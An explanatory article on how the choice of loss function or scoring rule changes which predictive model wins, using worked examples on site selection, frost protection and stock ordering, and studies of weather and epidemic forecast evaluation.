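# Choosing a loss function that fits the decision: squared error, rank-based losses and task-specific losses in model evaluation

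## What a loss function is and why it can change which model wins

A loss function scores each prediction against the actual outcome, with lower scores being better. To choose between predictive models, people run each one on cases with known outcomes and keep the model with the lowest average loss. Two reasonable loss functions can rank the same models differently, so the choice of loss function can affect which model they keep.

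People often choose a loss function out of habit. The most common default in science is squared error, the squared difference between prediction and outcome; its average over many cases is the mean squared error (MSE). Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, counted 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecasts by an average error, and 58 of them used squared error. Businesses more often use the absolute percentage error. In three surveys of firms published between 1995 and 2007, which Gneiting also collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it and at most 10% used squared error. A meteorologist and a sales planner who each followed the custom of their field could therefore pick different forecasts from the same set.

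### The parts of a decision

In decision theory, the loss L(a, y) measures how bad it is to have taken action a when the outcome is y. A model makes its prediction before the outcome is known, giving either a single number or a probability for each possible outcome, and somebody then acts. Sometimes the action is only to announce a number, in which case the prediction and the action are the same. More often the prediction leads to a different action, such as a treatment, a purchase or a visit, and the loss depends on that action.

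Nobody knows y when the time comes to act. What one can compute is the expected loss of an action, the average of its losses over the outcomes that may occur, weighted by their probabilities:

E[L(a, Y)] = Σ p(y) · L(a, y)

The action with the lowest expected loss under a given forecast is called the Bayes act, and it depends on the loss function as well as the forecast. Suppose a forecast gives a clinic a 70% chance of no cases next week and a 30% chance of ten, and someone has to report a single number. Under squared error, reporting 3 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21, while reporting 0 has an expected loss of 30. Under absolute error, which is the distance between the number and the outcome, reporting 0 is better, with an expected loss of 3 compared with 4.2 for reporting 3. For the same forecast, the Bayes act is the mean, 3, under squared error and the median, 0, under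 absolute error.

Regret is the loss suffered beyond what the best action in hindsight would have cost, or L(a, y) minus the smallest loss that any available action would have had under y. Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, set out why one may use it in place of the loss itself. Once the outcome is fixed, the subtracted amount is the same for every action, so the rule that minimises expected regret also minimises expected loss. The practical gain is a meaningful zero: no regret means that nobody could have done better, even knowing the outcome. (Some authors measure regret from the best possible predictor instead of from hindsight, which is a lower bar wherever the future is uncertain.)

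### Six sites and room for two

An agency has enough staff for two of six sites. A site's value is the number of people there who will need help. Three models have each predicted all six values, and the agency will go to the two sites with the highest predictions.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 | MSE | Sites chosen | Total at chosen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
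| True value | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | | 1 and 2 | 19 |
| Model A | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 1 and 3 | 14 |
| Model B | 20 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 35.2 | 1 and 2 | 19 |
| Model C | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 1 and 2 | 19 |

Model A is exactly right about four sites, but it puts site 2 too low by 4 and site 3 too high by 2, which is enough to rank the third-best site above the second-best. As a result, the agency reaches 14 people instead of a possible 19, a regret of 5. Model C has the same MSE, since its squared errors also add up to 20, but all of its errors are on sites the agency was never going to visit. It ranks the bottom four in reverse order, so it would do badly on a count of misordered pairs, yet its regret is zero. Model B doubles every value, and its MSE is more than ten times that of the others, but the agency would still send its staff to the right sites by using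 it.

This doesn't make B a good model in general. If the agency were ordering supplies for all six sites, B's predictions would lead it to buy 58 units for 29 people. C's lead over A also depends on the loss and the number of sites. Under absolute error, A does better, with an average of 1.00 against C's 1.33. If the agency finds staff for a third site, A's top three are the right ones and reach 23 people, while C's include site 6, the worst of all, and reach 20. A loss for picking sites must therefore specify how many will be picked.

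The reversals happen because squared error adds up the misses at every site, while the number of people reached depends only on which sites end up above the cut. A miss of 3 adds 9 to the total squared error wherever it occurs. It has no effect on the number of people reached if the chosen pair stays the same, but even a small miss can reduce that number substantially if it moves a good site out of the pair. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) give a general result in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They call a metric decision-aligned with a family of decisions if, under some weighting of those decisions, it ranks predictions exactly as their expected usefulness does. For the task of choosing the k highest-scoring items, MSE is not decision-aligned under any weighting of the different values of k.

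### Why imperfect models change places

A model that predicted 10, 9, 4, 3, 2, 1 would have won under every loss mentioned so far. When the future is uncertain, the nearest equivalent is a model that predicts the true probability of each outcome. That model has the best expected score under any proper scoring rule, a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. But different proper scoring rules give different rankings of imperfect models, even with infinite data, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives an example where the truth is a standard normal distribution, one forecast is too wide and the other is too narrow. The wide forecast scores better on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, while the narrow one scores better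 on the continuous ranked probability score, another common proper score.

A forecaster who knows the process behind the data can still lose if each forecast must be a single number. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a highly volatile asset and compared four forecasters. The statistician knows the process and predicts the true mean each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Mr. Bayes knows what the statistician knows but is also told in advance which error measure will apply, and he issues the Bayes act, which is the forecast with the lowest expected error under that measure.

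| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and the relative error divides it by the prediction. Each of the first three forecasters beats the other two on at least one measure, including the two who never look at the data. The statistician reports the mean, which is the right summary for squared error but the wrong one for the other three measures. The forecaster in the last row has the same knowledge but summarises it to suit each measure, and nobody beats that forecaster, so the statistician's knowledge is not at fault. Telling forecasters which loss will be used prevents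 this kind of reversal.

A harder case arises when everyone agrees on what to predict, such as the mean. Infinitely many loss functions have the mean as their Bayes act; they form the Bregman family, of which squared error is the best-known member. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) proves that the choice among them does not change the ranking of the models if three conditions hold together: the models are correctly specified, meaning that their form can match the process that produced the data; their parameters are free of estimation error; and one forecaster's information includes everything the other has. Under those conditions, the ranking depends only on which forecaster has more information, and more information always gives better ideal forecasts, as *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) shows in a general setting.

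If any one of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. Patton gives an example for each, and the one about information is perhaps the most instructive, because both forecasters use what they know perfectly. The outcome is the sum of two independent shocks and some noise. One is an ordinary shock that moves the outcome up or down by 1 with equal probability. The other is a crisis that occurs 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. Each forecaster can see only one of these shocks in advance. Losses that put more weight on errors at low values favour the forecaster who sees crises, while losses that put more weight on errors at high values favour the other.

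Estimation error can also change which model wins. In another example, a model with five lagged values matches the process exactly, but it has three more coefficients to estimate from 36 months of data than a rival with two lags. The five-lag model wins under squared error and the Bregman losses most similar to it. The two-lag model wins under Bregman losses that differ more from squared error, even though it is misspecified.

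Patton also compared real consensus forecasts of US inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Michigan survey of consumers. The two were similarly accurate. The professionals ranked higher under squared error, but the consumers ranked higher under Bregman losses that penalize errors in one direction more heavily. Among individual professionals, the order of some pairs was very sensitive to the loss, while the order of others held across a range of losses. Patton concludes that such sensitivity is the norm in many realistic settings. The proofs establish that reversals can happen, and his simulations suggest that they arise easily, but finding out how often they happen in a given field requires checking in that field.

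### Training loss and evaluation loss

A loss function is usually involved in fitting a model as well as in evaluating it. The training loss is the one a model is fitted to minimise, and the evaluation loss is the one used to compare finished models. They can be the same function but often are not.

Patton shows that, with a correctly specified model and plenty of data, all Bregman training losses lead to the same parameters. If the model is misspecified, the parameters depend on the loss, and so does where the errors fall. In his example, the outcome is the square of an input plus noise, and the forecaster wrongly fits a straight line, which cannot follow the curve everywhere. When the input's mean and variance are both 1, the best-fitting line under squared error has intercept 0 and slope 2. Under a Bregman loss with more weight on errors at low forecasts, the best-fitting line has intercept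 0.75 and slope 1, so it is flatter and fits better at low inputs. Under one with more weight on errors at high forecasts, it has intercept −3 and slope 4.

Whether a model's errors matter depends on where the decision changes. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on fitting models to decisions, describes a traveller choosing between two routes. One route has a fixed cost of 1, and the other's cost depends on a number x that summarises conditions such as the weather. The traveller should switch routes at about x = 1. A line fitted by least squares follows the cost data well over the whole range but puts the switch at x = 4, while a line with a much worse overall fit puts it in the right place. The least-squares line's accuracy beyond x = 4 doesn't help the traveller, because the choice there is already obvious.

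The same reversal can occur on a large scale in real data. De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues (2026), in *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry*, studied models that identify a molecule from its mass spectrum. The model predicts a fingerprint, a string of 4,096 bits marking which chemical substructures are present, and a search then finds the closest match among up to 256 candidate molecules. On one benchmark, training the stronger of two network types to maximise overlap with the true fingerprint gave the best overlap of any training loss, 22.1 out of 100, and put the right molecule first for 9.4% of spectra. Training the same type of network to distinguish the right molecule from the other candidates put it first for 18.5% of spectra, but overlap was only 8.1, even in a separate version tuned for overlap.

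Their explanation is that a spectrum can leave several molecules possible, and the fingerprint that is best on average may then be a compromise between them. In a toy example with five-bit fingerprints, four candidates have fingerprints 11000, 10100, 10010 and 11001, with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. Choosing the more probable value for each bit separately gives 10000, which matches none of the four. Choosing the most probable molecule gives 11001. If the spectrum left only one molecule possible, the two methods would give the same fingerprint.

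People often have good reasons not to train on the evaluation loss. The first is computational. Training usually adjusts the model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A loss that depends on which sites make the top k gives no direction to follow, because a slight change in the predictions almost never changes the selection. *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models to select a top K subset* (Heuton, Muench and colleagues, 2025) had to add random noise to the rankings to get a usable signal. The second reason is statistical. Liu explains that a correctly specified model learns more slowly from decision losses than from prediction errors, because a decision discards much of the information in the data. The gains can also be small. Heuton and colleagues forecast overdose deaths in census tracts and chose 100 tracts for intervention. They measured the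 deaths in the chosen tracts as a share of the deaths in the best 100 tracts in hindsight. Training directly for the choice raised this share by 0.04 in the Chicago area and by less than 0.01 in Massachusetts.

A loss can also be used during training to decide which version of a model to keep. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied the training loss, the criterion for keeping a version and the final metric separately, on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. When training ran to its planned end and the criterion was used only to pick among the saved versions, the final metric often worked as well as a validation loss, or better. When the criterion also determined when to stop training, using the final metric could leave a larger gap between the chosen version and the best one. No criterion was best in every case. The evaluation loss is therefore the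 first choice for judging finished models, but the case for using it to guide training is weaker and depends on the situation.

### Fixed by the problem or chosen for the solution

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, distinguishes two views of what a loss is. In the first, the problem determines the loss. If someone has to sort messages into two bins and every mistake is equally bad, the loss is settled before they write any code. In the second, the loss is part of the solution, a function that the problem doesn't specify but that makes the optimisation tractable. Log loss, which penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is often used this way.

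Langford prefers the first view and suspects that the second leads people to choose a loss because it is convenient. He mentions a contest that one entrant would have won but for a single case, where the entry gave the correct answer a very low probability. Log loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It is hard to think of many real tasks in which one confident mistake should outweigh everything else. Still, you can't tell from the formula alone which view applies. One of Langford's readers replied that for someone compressing data to send over a wire, log loss measures the length of the message, so the problem itself calls for that loss.

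A small error on a proxy loss can limit the error on the real loss. *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification*, a later post on Langford's blog, examines how tight that limit is when the real loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It uses regret, which is how much worse a predictor's loss is than that of the best possible predictor. With hinge loss, the proxy used in support vector machines, the regret in error rate is at most twice the proxy regret. With squared error, it is at most twice the square root of the proxy regret. A proxy regret of 0.01 therefore guarantees an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best possible for hinge loss and within 20 for squared error. Both limits shrink to zero as the proxy regret does, which is reassuring for a flexible model with a lot of data. A misspecified model may never get its proxy regret that low, and then the guarantee is of little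 use for predicting how well it will do on the real task.

The first view requires knowing what errors cost, which is not always possible. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) distinguishes two situations. In one, the decision-maker knows the economic costs of acting on a bad forecast, and the loss should reflect them. In the other, the costs are unclear, and the loss is only a tool for ranking forecasts. Because the ranking depends on the loss, anyone who can choose the loss after seeing the results can manipulate the ranking. The paper therefore recommends fixing the loss before inspecting the data and telling the forecasters what it is. It leaves the choice of loss as an open problem.

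## Describing the decision and turning it into a score

When somebody will act on a prediction, the loss can be derived from the decision, but people often skip that step. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) looked at applied studies of epidemic forecasting, all of which had involved public health agencies. They found none that explicitly connected how forecasts were scored with how they were used.

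### What to find out first

Before writing a formula, the evaluator needs to know who acts, which actions they can take, what limits their choice, how bad each kind of error is, and whether acting changes the outcome.

Who acts on a prediction can change what a model should predict, as well as how to score it. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tests AI weather models on the Indian monsoon, starting from farmers' decisions about when to plant. Common definitions of the start of the rainy season use continental winds, or a single rainfall threshold for every region, and are of little use for local planting decisions. The paper therefore defines the onset in a way that suits planting. It reports the average timing error and the rates of misses and false alarms, because a farmer who plants on a false alarm may lose the crop if the seeds germinate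 long before there is enough rain.

The list of actions should contain what the person could do when the forecast arrives. In the example of six sites and staff for two, there are 15 possible pairs. With staff for all six, there would be nothing to decide, and no model could do better than another. Limits can sometimes be relaxed. Gerding and colleagues note that officials short of medical supplies may be able to move money from other measures. If nobody knows the limit in advance, one can compute the loss for several plausible limits and average the results.

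Only the differences in loss between actions matter, so hail can be left out if it would destroy the crop whatever the grower did. The unit doesn't matter either, since doubling every loss leaves the best action and the ranking of models unchanged, and it need not be money. Gerding and colleagues count units of unmet medical need and treat each as equally bad wherever it occurs, though they mention that the loss could differ by place or include the costs of storage and transport.

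One easily overlooked part of the decision is whether acting changes the outcome. A grower who covers an orchard doesn't change the weather, so the temperature record later shows how every possible action would have turned out. But vaccination can prevent the outbreak a model predicted, and the model then looks wrong even if it was right about what would have happened without the vaccines. Gerding and colleagues therefore limit their method to resources such as hospital beds, oxygen and ventilators, which meet a need without preventing it. Scoring a forecast used for vaccination would also require an estimate of how much the vaccines helped, because the outcome without them was never observed.

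### Three steps from a loss to a score

Once these questions have answers, Gerding and colleagues describe a general procedure for scoring a probability forecast F:

1. Specify a loss s(x, y) for taking action x when the outcome is y.
2. Find the Bayes act x^F, the action with the lowest expected loss under F.
3. Score the forecast by the loss that this action incurs: S(F, y) = s(x^F, y).

Suppose a fruit grower can do nothing tonight, cover the trees or heat the orchard. The losses, in thousands of euros, are as follows.

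| Action | No frost | Light frost | Hard frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Cover | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Heat | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In step 2, we work out the expected loss of each action under each of three forecasts for the same night. In step 3, we use the outcome, which here is a hard frost.

| Forecast | Chance of no, light and hard frost | Expected loss: do nothing | Expected loss: cover | Expected loss: heat | Bayes act | Score after a hard frost |
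|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 16 | 15 | 30 | Cover | 60 |
| 2 | 50%, 20%, 30% | 34 | 25 | 30 | Cover | 60 |
| 3 | 30%, 20%, 50% | 54 | 35 | 30 | Heat | 30 |

Forecast 2 gave a hard frost three times the probability that forecast 1 did, so its log loss would be lower, at 1.20 against 2.30. But the grower would have covered the trees and lost the same amount under either forecast. Only forecast 3 would have led the grower to act differently. On a night without frost, it would have had the highest loss of the three, 30 against 10, so the comparison needs an average over many nights.

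The procedure assumes that the grower trusts the forecast completely and has no other information. Real officials and growers combine forecasts with other information, and Gerding and colleagues say they use the assumption only for evaluation. A forecast with a good score therefore may not improve on what people already do. To find out whether it would, one has to score current practice too. In their application, Gerding and colleagues included a rule that divided supplies in proportion to population.

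### Why the score is proper

A forecaster can't expect to improve this score by reporting something other than what they believe. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show this for virtually any decision problem, and the proof takes one line. Let F be what the forecaster believes and G any other forecast they could report. Then, with expectations taken under F,

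E_F[S(F, Y)] = E_F[s(x^F, Y)] ≤ E_F[s(x^G, Y)] = E_F[S(G, Y)]

Both equalities follow from step 3 of the procedure. The inequality holds because x^F is, by definition, the action with the lowest expected loss under F, and x^G is another available action. The loss can have any shape, as long as a best action exists, so the score would still be proper if the grower replaced every number in the table of losses.

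However, a dishonest forecast may achieve the same expected score as an honest one. A forecaster who believes forecast 1 can report forecast 2 and expect the same score, since both lead the grower to cover the trees. A score is strictly proper if only the honest forecast minimises its expected value, and a score derived from a few actions usually isn't strictly proper. If a forecast serves several decisions, an evaluator can add up their losses. The sum is still proper, because honesty minimises the expected value of each part, and it is strictly proper if at least one part is.

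The guarantee also depends on forecasters knowing in advance how they will be scored. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many teams, with 23 quantiles for each prediction. (A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding; the median is the 50% quantile.) Gerding and colleagues needed whole distributions to find the Bayes acts, so they filled in the rest of each distribution themselves. They show that the resulting score would have been proper if they had announced the method beforehand, but is improper when applied afterwards. They suggest telling teams how the score works and asking them to submit the actions along with their forecasts.

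### What a generic score assumes

Conversely, every proper score is the loss from some decision problem, as *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) both state. In one such problem, the available actions are the forecasts themselves, and the loss from announcing a forecast is its score. Because the score is proper, the best action is to announce what one believes, so the three steps return the original score.

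A decision that consists of announcing a forecast may seem like a trick. For yes-or-no events, however, there is a version with real decisions in it. Suppose someone must treat a patient or not, and scale the costs so that one false alarm and one miss add up to 1. Let c be the false alarm's share. Each value of c then describes a different decision-maker, and many generic scores are weighted averages of the losses that these people would suffer. Schneider and colleagues list the weights:

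- The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1, gives every value of c the same weight. Half of its weight therefore goes to people for whom a false alarm is worse than a miss.
- Log loss gives c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). At c = 0.01, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the weight is about 25 times what it is at c = 0.5.
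- Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, puts all of its weight on c = 0.5, where the two errors are equally bad.

Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights pathological. That seems harsh on the Brier score if a forecast will serve thousands of strangers and we don't know how much each kind of error would harm them. The criticism is fair for a cancer clinic's forecast, because nearly everyone would agree that a missed case is worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

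Squared error implicitly assumes that a forecaster must always give a number. Schneider and colleagues consider a forecaster who can either give a number and be penalized by the squared error, or decline and take a fixed penalty. MSE matches this decision only when the penalty for declining is infinite, so it can't reward a model for identifying which of its predictions are unreliable.

People seldom choose these assumptions on purpose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many evaluations used the weighted interval score, which adds up penalties for the quantiles in a forecast. The usual version gives all quantile levels equal weight. According to Gerding and colleagues, its designers proposed those weights because the result approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), not because they suited a public health decision. The CRPS is a standard score that compares a whole forecast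 distribution with the outcome.

A generic score can favour a forecast that leads to the wrong action over one that leads to the right one. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, discusses an example with three classes, where the Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for all three. A forecast of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 scores 0.520 when the second class is the true one. A forecast of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 scores 0.653 when the first class is the true one. Lower is better, so the first forecast gets the better score, even though its most probable class is wrong. This is reasonable in that the first forecast gave the true class a higher probability. But it is the wrong order if somebody will act on the most probable class and every mistake is equally bad. Ahmadian therefore adds a fixed penalty whenever the most probable class is wrong. The combined score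 is strictly proper, provided that a fixed rule settles ties.

### Matching the decision to a family of losses

Most decisions that people make with predictions fall into one of four types, each with its own Bayes act and family of losses.

| Type of decision | Example | Bayes act | Family of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a quantity | Order medicine for one hospital | The mean, if the cost grows with the square of the error; a quantile, if each unit of shortage or surplus has a fixed cost | Squared error and other Bregman losses; quantile losses, including absolute error |
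| Act or not | Treat a patient | Act if the probability is above a threshold that depends on the costs | Numbers of false alarms and misses, each multiplied by its cost |
| Pick k | Send staff to two of six sites | The k items with the highest expected outcomes | Outcome missed, compared with the best k in hindsight |
| Divide a budget | Split a stock of ventilators among states | The division that gives every place the same forecast chance of having enough, if a shortage is equally bad everywhere | Unmet need, as in the allocation score |

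The same predictions can inform several types of decision. Forecasts of hospital admissions might help a manager order supplies for one hospital, a city decide whether to open an overflow ward, and a national agency divide its ventilators. The best model may be different for each decision.

When someone decides case by case whether to act, the total loss is a sum over cases, so a better prediction for one case reduces the total by the same amount whatever the model predicted for the others. Schneider and colleagues prove that a metric can match such a loss only if whether a change to one prediction counts as an improvement never depends on the other predictions. This rules out expected calibration error, a popular measure that groups cases with similar predicted probabilities and compares each group's average prediction with how often the event occurred. Raising the predicted probability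 for one case can improve or worsen the score, depending on which other cases are in the group.

Picking k items and dividing a budget are different, because the items compete, as the six sites did. The chooser may also care about more than the expected outcome. Schneider and colleagues describe a cautious version of picking k, in which the chooser subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each item's expected value before taking the top k. A model then has to estimate its own uncertainty well, which squared error doesn't reward.

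### Quality and value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three kinds of goodness in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). Consistency is agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is agreement between the forecast and what happened. Value is the benefit that decision-makers get from using it. In these terms, a proper score encourages consistency, a generic score measures some aspect of quality, and a score derived from a decision estimates value.

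The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which is linked to the World Meteorological Organization, gives examples of forecasts whose quality and value differ. A model may correctly predict isolated thunderstorms in a region but put them in the wrong places. The forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone writing a public forecast for the region. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value, because everybody already expects clear skies.

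The group's third example is fog at airports, where missing an event is so harmful that forecasters may deliberately predict fog too often. Squared-error scores penalize this, and the group suggests that the hit rate, the share of fog events that were predicted, may be more useful. However, a forecaster who predicts fog every day has a perfect hit rate. With the three-step procedure, forecasters do not need to exaggerate. They report an honest probability, and the airport's loss function accounts for the harm of a miss, so the airport prepares for fog even when the probability is low.

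Murphy reports that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value can fall as quality rises unless one takes the many aspects of quality into account. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a set of tests for forecasts of dangerous weather, notes that evaluators often neglect value because many people assume that high quality brings it automatically. The benchmark checks consistency and quality.

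Value also differs between users of the same forecast. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) evaluates forecasts of unusually high or low values of variables such as temperature. It compares a single best-guess forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. One day ahead, the single forecast was no better than a fixed policy based on past frequencies for people whose protection cost less than about 5% of the loss it would prevent. The ensemble was still useful when protection cost 1% of the loss. People with cheap protection want to act on small risks, which a single forecast can't show.

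### Frost, heat and wind power

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) applies the whole procedure to two weather models. IFS ENS, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, simulates the physics of the atmosphere from many slightly different starting points. ArchesWeatherGen, or Arches, is a machine-learning model trained on past weather that generates samples of what could come next. The study used 50 forecasts per model for each date in 2021, up to 15 days ahead, and compared the models over Europe by standard scores and then by the costs of decisions.

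In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants that die at or below a threshold temperature θ and are safe from 3°C above it. Leaving plants unprotected gives a loss of 10r if they die, where r is between 0 and 1. Unnecessary protection gives a loss of 10(1 − r), and protection that saves the plants gives no loss. Between the two temperatures, both losses change linearly. With θ = 0°C and r = 0.6, a missed frost is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and protection has the lower loss below 1.8°C, where the two lines cross. For each forecast, Raeth and Ludwig averaged the loss of each action over the 50 predicted temperatures, chose the action with the lower average, and calculated its loss at the temperature that occurred.

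At 15 days ahead, the two models had similar CRPS values for temperature but led to different costs. Relying on Arches cost up to 15% less than relying on IFS ENS when the threshold was low, representing hardy plants, and up to 11% more when it was high, representing plants that mild cold can damage. The thresholds ranged only from −4°C to 4°C, so two growers in the same district could have good reason to choose different models.

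Raeth and Ludwig attribute this to where the decision changes, as with the traveller's two routes. A model needs accurate probabilities near the crossing point, where small errors can change the action, but its accuracy matters less elsewhere. CRPS covers the whole range of temperatures, so a model's strength in one part can offset its weakness in another. Raeth and Ludwig think a simpler explanation, that one model runs too warm or too cold, is unlikely to be the main cause. Such a bias can look like skill when one kind of error counts more, but a standard check found no systematic bias at the lead times with the largest differences, and the differences persisted when both errors counted equally.

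The heat task has the same structure. The decision is whether to protect vulnerable people, and the thresholds run from 30°C to 38°C. Standard scores were again similar, but Arches led to costs up to 9% lower for forecasts 10 days ahead at high thresholds. It did better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. At a threshold of 36°C, there was no difference between the models in many places in central Europe, because it never got hot enough there for either model to trigger protection.

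In the wind-power task, the operator of an offshore wind farm either promises to deliver one of ten amounts of power or switches the turbines off. Larger promises earn more, but the operator pays a penalty for any shortfall. The differences in cost were small, with Arches slightly ahead. Raeth and Ludwig suspect they were small because the operator's best promise changes across the whole range of wind speeds and errors cost about the same everywhere. Such a decision loss measures much the same thing as CRPS, so the two give similar rankings. If they are right, a generic score is a reasonable substitute for a decision loss when the decision depends on the whole range of outcomes, but using one is risky when the decision depends on a single threshold.

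The study also measured the cost gap, the difference between the cost a user expected from the forecast and the actual cost, which matters to anyone who has to budget. For frost forecasts 15 days ahead, the gap with Arches ranged from 19% smaller than with IFS ENS to 15% larger. But a small gap doesn't mean that the decisions were good. When the wind forecast was very uncertain and the penalty was high, the cheapest choice was often to switch the turbines off. Switching them off has a constant cost, so the gap was zero regardless of the wind.

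Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather decisions that someone had already written down as cost functions and found none, perhaps because real ones are commercially or politically sensitive. They made up plausible functions for illustration and varied the settings, so none of these costs came from a real grower, city or wind farm. The 15% and 11% figures are also the largest differences among many settings in a single year, and the study judged each model against its own reference data, which could affect results near a threshold. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what anyone would save by switching models. The change of winner between low and high thresholds is stronger evidence, because it followed a steady pattern as the threshold rose and appeared in both the costs and the cost gap.

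Schneider and colleagues tested metrics on a case with real payoffs, in which a wind-farm operator sells electricity a day ahead and bids only when the forecast is certain enough. They ranked models by each metric and compared each ranking with the ranking by the operator's payoffs, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The median correlation was 0.09 for MSE, −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for expected calibration error. Two metrics that average the losses from a range of hypothetical decisions did best, but their median was only 0.16, and in repeated tests their values ranged from below zero to about 0.4. The hypothetical decisions resembled the operator's but did not match its costs. The resulting metrics beat the generic scores but did not reliably identify the most profitable model.

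## When the predicted quantity itself is used

Some decisions use the predicted number directly, as when a shop orders as many units as a model predicts it will sell, or an insurer sets aside the amount a model predicts it will pay out. Because the outcome is uncertain, any single number summarizes several possibilities, and the loss function determines which summary is best.

### One forecast of demand, three best orders

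Suppose a shop stocks a spare part. Next week's demand will be 0 with probability 0.6, 10 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.1. The mean is 8 and the median is 0. The table compares three predictions, assuming the shop orders the predicted amount. The stock cost is 1 for each unit left over and 4 for each unit short.

| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected stock cost |
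|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 216 | 9.6 | 24 |
| 10 | 220 | 10 | 22 |

Each loss has a different best prediction, which is better under that loss than every other possible number, not just the other two in the table. A better model wouldn't settle which prediction to use, because the probabilities are already exactly right.

For squared error, write μ for the mean of the outcome Y and x for the prediction. Then

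(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)²

On average, μ − Y is zero, so the middle term disappears and

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + Var(Y)

The variance, 216 here, is the same whatever the shop predicts. The other term is the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, so it is zero when the shop predicts the mean. It adds 64 for a prediction of 0 and 4 for a prediction of 10.

For the stock cost, let u be the cost of a missing unit and o the cost of a spare one. If the shop already has x units, one more saves u when demand turns out to be above x and costs o when it doesn't. Adding the unit is worthwhile as long as

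u · P(Y > x) > o · P(Y ≤ x), or equivalently P(Y ≤ x) < u / (u + o)

The shop should therefore order the smallest quantity for which the probability of having enough is at least u / (u + o). This quantity is the quantile of demand at level u / (u + o), and in this example the level is 4/5. The probability of having enough is 0.6 for any order below 10 and jumps to 0.9 at 10, so the best order is 10. On average, each of the first ten units saves 1.6 and costs 0.6, so the expected cost falls from 32 to 22. An eleventh unit would save only 0.4 and cost 0.9. Absolute error corresponds to equal costs, which make the level 1/2 and the quantile the median, so it leads to an order of 0.

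The shop needs only a rough estimate of its costs, because ordering 10 units is best whenever a missing unit costs between 1.5 and 9 times as much as a spare one. Below that range the shop should order nothing, and above it the shop should order 50. If demand could take many closely spaced values, the best order would change more gradually with the cost ratio.

Lumpy demand like this is common. In the University of Nicosia's 2020 *M5 competition*, teams forecast Walmart sales, and most of the 42,840 series had sporadic sales that included zeros. Absolute percentage error is undefined in a week without sales, because it divides by the outcome. Gneiting shows that even when outcomes are always positive, it tends to favor predictions far below both the mean and the median.

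### Choosing a summary before choosing a loss

If the shop's manager asked only for "a forecast", an analyst could reasonably answer 0, 8 or 10. Real surveys can be ambiguous too. Patton points out that the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists what they "expect" inflation to be, which a statistician would read as a request for the mean. The Livingston survey, the oldest survey of economists' expectations, just asks for their forecast. Gneiting argues that it is not meaningful to request a number and then score it without saying which summary is wanted or which loss will be used. The person asking should either announce the loss in advance or name the summary they want and score it with a loss that suits it.

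The technical term for such a loss is consistent. A loss S is consistent for a summary T, such as the mean or the median, if a forecaster who reports T can never expect to do better by reporting something else:

E_F[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E_F[S(x, Y)] for every distribution F and every report x

A loss function is strictly consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if reporting the true value of that quantity gives a lower expected loss than any other report. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, as long as the variance is finite. Consistency for single-number forecasts corresponds to properness for probability forecasts.

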